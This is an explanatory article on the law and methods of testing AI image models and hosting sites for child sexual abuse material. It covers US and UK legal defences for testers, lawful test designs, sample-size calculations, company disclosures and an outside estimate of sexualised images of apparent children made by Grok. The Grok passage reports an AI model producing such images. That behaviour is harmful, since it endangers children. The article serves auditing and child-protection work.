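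Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, that US law has no exemption that lets an approved organisation test whether an AI system can produce CSAM. Even a test that a model passes may be legally risky, because an attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States whatever the person's intent and whether or not it succeeds, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026).

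The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, based partly on 52 interviews, found that legal risk was hindering testing at mainstream AI companies. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that the nonprofit would test more if the law made clear which parts of the work were risky. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but a state can't protect anyone from federal charges.

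Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for companies that test their models. She told Mithani that the Department of Justice could also publicly promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security research in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw that promise. One objection is that offenders might pose as testers. Pfefferkorn would limit the protection to a company's employees and contractors, which would reduce that danger but exclude independent researchers. After the Grok scandal in January 2026, she called for immediate hearings, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

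Two Senate bills deal with nearby problems:

- The PROACTIV AI Data Act, announced in Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), would give developers limited protection when they screen training data for known CSAM. It wouldn't cover tests of what a finished model can produce.
- The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have the standards agency NIST develop benchmarks for preventing synthetic CSAM and run a voluntary test programme for vendors. Its text gives testers no immunity.

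The second bill would also let developers and victims sue anyone who offers the public a tool designed and promoted for defeating a model's safeguards against CSAM. It has no exception for testing tools, so a firm that sold such software to auditors might have to defend the software's purpose in court. The bill's sponsor introduced it on 21 July 2026, and FYI's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action.

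Companies' terms of service also deter outside testers, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A company can promise not to ban or sue people who test its model in good faith, but that promise doesn't bind federal prosecutors.

### The UK's testing defence

Parliament has gone further than Congress, although its testing defence was not yet in operation in November 2026, according to Mai and colleagues. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June, lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Testers aren't protected until both Houses of Parliament approve the regulations and ministers then authorise each tester.

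The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that officials wanted the power because companies could not lawfully check whether their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. An earlier version of the bill covered only investigations of tools built to create CSAM, but the enacted version also covers testing whether a general-purpose model could be misused.

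The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation among the candidates for authorisation. Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend it, charge fees and make serious breaches a crime punishable by a fine. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds that authorised organisations could possess illegal image generators to study them. Section 111 does not require developers to test. When ministers announced the plan, some campaigners argued that more needed to be done, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

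Section 112 lists the offences that the defence can cover, including making or possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing prohibited drawings and possessing extreme pornography. In August 2026, the list on the official legislation site omitted section 67H, the offence that covers adults who look under 16 or plausibly pretend to be.

The omission may be an oversight. The testing clauses date from November 2025, and the Commons didn't propose section 67H until April 2026. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation. According to the memorandum, they wanted that power partly in case later legislation "inadvertently fails" to update the list.

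Until section 67H is added to the listed offences, authorised testers will have less protection for adult content that signals youth than for material that plainly shows children. Suppose a tester asks a model for a sexual image of a couple in their twenties, one of whom pretends to be 15. If both figures look adult, the image isn't a pseudo-photograph of a child, so the listed offences may not apply. If the figures also look real, the image might fall under section 67H. The tester could argue that they had a legitimate reason to possess it, but would have to prove this in court.

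Section 111 is also of little use to hosting sites, because it covers the testing of technology that might *create* prohibited material, and a classifier that scans uploads doesn't create any. A site probably couldn't rely on the defence to build a CSAM collection for measuring its classifier's recall.

### Lawful tests

A service can still learn a good deal without making or acquiring illegal material. Each of these tests leaves a different gap:

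| Test | What it measures | What it can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Age estimation on ordinary photographs of people whose ages are known | Errors on either side of 18 | Errors on sexual material, where faces may be hidden or badly lit |
| The whole moderation system on films of consenting, verified adults | How often it takes adults for minors | How many minors it misses |
| A classifier that an authorised body runs on CSAM it already holds | How many known minors it finds | Its errors on adults, or on kinds of material the body doesn't hold |
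| Requests sent to a model's refusal checks with the image generator disconnected | How often the checks stop a request | How old the figure in the image would have looked |
| Non-sexual portraits of figures whom the request describes as adults | How young the model makes adults look | Whether a sexual request changes their apparent age |
| A random sample of appeals | How often reviewers had made a mistake | Mistakes that nobody appealed |

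The photographs for the first test should include several hundred people at each age from 14 to 24, because an average across all ages hides the errors near 18. Using photographs of children also raises a question of consent, even when the photographs are public. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) used pictures from a celebrity child's social media profiles, and the researchers later considered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead.

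To count false positives, a site can ask verified performers aged 18 to 24 for permission to run their existing films through the system again. Reviewers shouldn't know which files are part of the test. The site needs to intercept each result before anyone acts on it, or it could mistakenly report a volunteer to NCMEC.

When an authorised body tests a classifier, the developer hands over a fixed version with a fixed threshold. The body runs it on its own computers and returns only counts for each age group, so the files never leave those computers. This is slow, and Mithani reports that Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM. The final test should use files that played no part in training or earlier tests, because a developer who adjusts the classifier after every result will gradually fit it to the files used in those tests.

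Tests of refusals should include many lawful requests about people who are clearly adults, because otherwise a model that declines everything sexual would get a perfect score. With an image model, the developer records whether the checks would have let each request through. With a text model, software can stop the reply after the first few words, which usually show whether the model has refused. A US company should still take legal advice on the wording of the requests, given the law on attempts.

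The portrait test is the most useful of these for checking apparent age in generated images, and it doesn't require making sexual ones. A developer can generate thousands of portraits of clothed 20-year-olds and ask viewers how old each person looks. If a sixth look under 18, the model is making adults look too young.

### Harmless stand-ins and tests without images

Researchers can also replace the forbidden combination with a harmless one. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* used "child wearing glasses" to study whether removing children from the training data stops a model from depicting them. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in preliminary results from such an experiment, the model could still produce a child wearing glasses after her team's software had removed about 94% of the images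 of children from the training data.

That is good evidence against relying on filtering alone. It doesn't give a failure rate for sexual images, because combining children with nudity may be easier or harder for a model than combining them with glasses.

Suriyakumar and colleagues avoided generating images altogether. They studied LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image model to a new subject or style and that people share on sites such as Civitai. Their software runs the adapted model on random noise, records activity inside the network and stops before the result becomes a picture. It repeats this with *m* samples of noise and averages the results:

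signature of the add-on = (response 1 + response 2 + … + response *m*) ÷ *m*

A classifier then learns to match each signature to the kind of material the add-on was trained on. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained 1,000 add-ons on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography, and used 1,024 samples of noise for each. They used three base models and varied the training settings so that the classifier couldn't rely on them as clues. For CSAM, they accessed existing add-ons through authorised bodies.

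The method reliably detected both kinds of sexual specialisation. A simpler method that examined the add-on's raw numbers sometimes scored higher, but the researchers found that it was partly recognising particular collections of training images. A site needs a method that also works on new collections.

The test detects only add-ons trained directly on CSAM. It can miss a harmful result that comes from combining two add-ons, and it doesn't measure how old a figure looks. A site that wants to apply it to adult content that signals youth would need a third group of add-ons, trained on lawful films of verified adults who look young, to see whether the classifier mistakes them for ones trained on CSAM.

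### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 1% of borderline requests produce a figure who looks under 18. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95% confidence, that chance has to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

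The developer therefore needs 299 trials, or about 300, without a single failure. To show a rate below 0.1% it needs about 3,000. If some trials fail, it needs more of them to support the same claim:

| Failures | Trials needed to put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The developer should choose the number of trials in advance, because a developer that keeps adding trials until the result looks good enough will claim success too often.

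Trials also have to be independent. If 300 images come from ten requests repeated 30 times each, images from the same request will tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians adjust for this with:

effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of images per request and *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 images provide about as much information as 44 independent ones, so a test with no failures puts the failure rate below about 7% rather than 1%. Testing 300 different requests would give a much tighter limit than repeating ten requests 30 times each.

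The calculation applies separately to each group, so a developer that wants the same assurance for men and women from three regions needs about 300 trials for each of the six combinations, or 1,800 in all. OpenAI's sexual-content result for Images 2.5 was consistent with a test of 193 prompts.

If users make a million borderline requests, a failure rate below 1% could still produce up to 10,000 images of figures who look under 18. The rate also applies only to requests like those in the test, so testing 300 easy requests would show very little about how the model responds when users keep asking for a younger figure.

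### What companies disclose

Meta's regular enforcement reports give the number of items it acted on for child sexual exploitation, the share it found before users reported them (the "proactive rate"), and figures for appeals and restored content. The proactive rate is easy to confuse with recall, but it covers only the items Meta acted on, while recall is the share of all illegal files that the software finds. Suppose a site holds 1,000 illegal files. Its software finds 495, users report another five, and nobody notices the rest. The proactive rate is 99%, but recall is about 50%.

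The amount of content Meta restores is a rough measure of its wrong removals, and it is biased in the same way as any figure based on appeals. Meta's reports don't give separate figures for verified adults who look young, so a reader can't tell how often Meta mistakes them for children.

The EU's temporary 2021 regulation on scanning private messages went further, requiring companies that scanned voluntarily to report their error rates. But the European Commission's 2023 review found that companies had supplied different kinds of data that were hard to compare. An error rate depends heavily on its definition. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, a company could publish an error rate of either 82% (the share of flags that were wrong) or 4% (the share of all images wrongly flagged).

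AI system cards sometimes contain better measurements, but they rarely cover this subject. OpenAI's 2025 figures for telling adults from children in uploaded photographs are an exception. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but the company had not described its method in detail.

Outside assessors can make test results more credible, but in the United States they are subject to the same criminal law as the developer. Appointing an assessor for general safety also doesn't show that anyone has examined how the system handles apparent age. A company that cites an outside assessment as evidence on this point should publish the part of the assessor's remit that covers sexual content and age.

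### The Aylo settlement

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission and the state of Utah accused Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, of deceiving users about its efforts to keep CSAM and non-consensual material off its sites. Aylo settled, agreeing to pay Utah $5 million and to run a programme to prevent such material. It must verify that everyone shown was an adult and consented, and take down older videos until it has done so.

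An auditor can check compliance with these duties without estimating anyone's age. Suppose the auditor draws 299 published videos at random and finds a matched identity document for every performer in each one. By the earlier calculation, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the site's videos lack proper records. On a site with a million videos, nearly 10,000 could still lack them.

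The auditor should also test the documents themselves, because a file may contain somebody else's genuine passport. Checking records can't show whether Aylo's software would recognise a minor in a new upload, or whether its moderators treat young-looking adults consistently. But an auditor can check records without handling CSAM.

### Estimating Grok's output from outside

Outsiders can sometimes audit a model without its developer's cooperation. Grok published its images on X, so the Center for Countering Digital Hate could draw a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million. Software sorted the images, and people checked those it identified as showing children. The group then scaled up the results to the full set.

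The group estimated that about 23,000 images appeared to show children, which corresponds to about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. If the age labels were right, the estimate is precise enough to show that the problem was large.

Mistakes about age could change the figure much more than chance could. The sample contained about 13,000 sexualised images. If reviewers had mistaken even 1% of them for images of children, those 130 errors would exceed the entire count. Human checking makes this error less likely, but it doesn't find children whom the software had labelled as adults, so the true number could also be higher. The group could have shown how much the estimate depends on age labels by having several people judge each borderline image separately and publishing a range.

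Outsiders can use this method only when a model's output is public. They can't draw a random sample of images from private conversations, so for most services the company has to supply the sample or do the counting itself.

### A minimum audit record

A service can publish most of an audit without revealing its search terms or how to get past its filters. The numbers in this example are invented:

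| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule and date | Hosting rule, version 4, with the countries and laws it covers |
| System | Classifier version, threshold, and the action that follows a flag |
| Tester and legal basis | An outside auditor for adults; an authorised body for CSAM |
| Verified adults aged 18–24 | 1,200 tested, 96 wrongly flagged: 8%, with a 95% range of 7–10% |
| Known minors aged 16–17 | 400 tested, 60 missed: 15%, with a 95% range of 12–19% |
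| Results by group | The same counts by sex, region and image quality, including files with no age estimate |
| Portrayed age | Errors on adults playing minors, separate from errors about performers' ages |
| Generated figures | Number of different requests, number of images, and how many viewers took for under 18 |
| Reviewer agreement | The full table of decisions, with Cohen's kappa |
| Removals and reports | Separate totals, with the number of reports later withdrawn |
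| Appeals and cleared files | Outcomes and waiting times, plus a random check of files left up |
| Untested questions | Sexual images of borderline apparent age, because no legal defence was available |

The rows for verified adults and known minors should appear together, because moving the threshold reduces errors for one group and increases them for the other. A service should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model, the threshold or the wording of the rule, and keep the earlier results so that readers can see which error grew.
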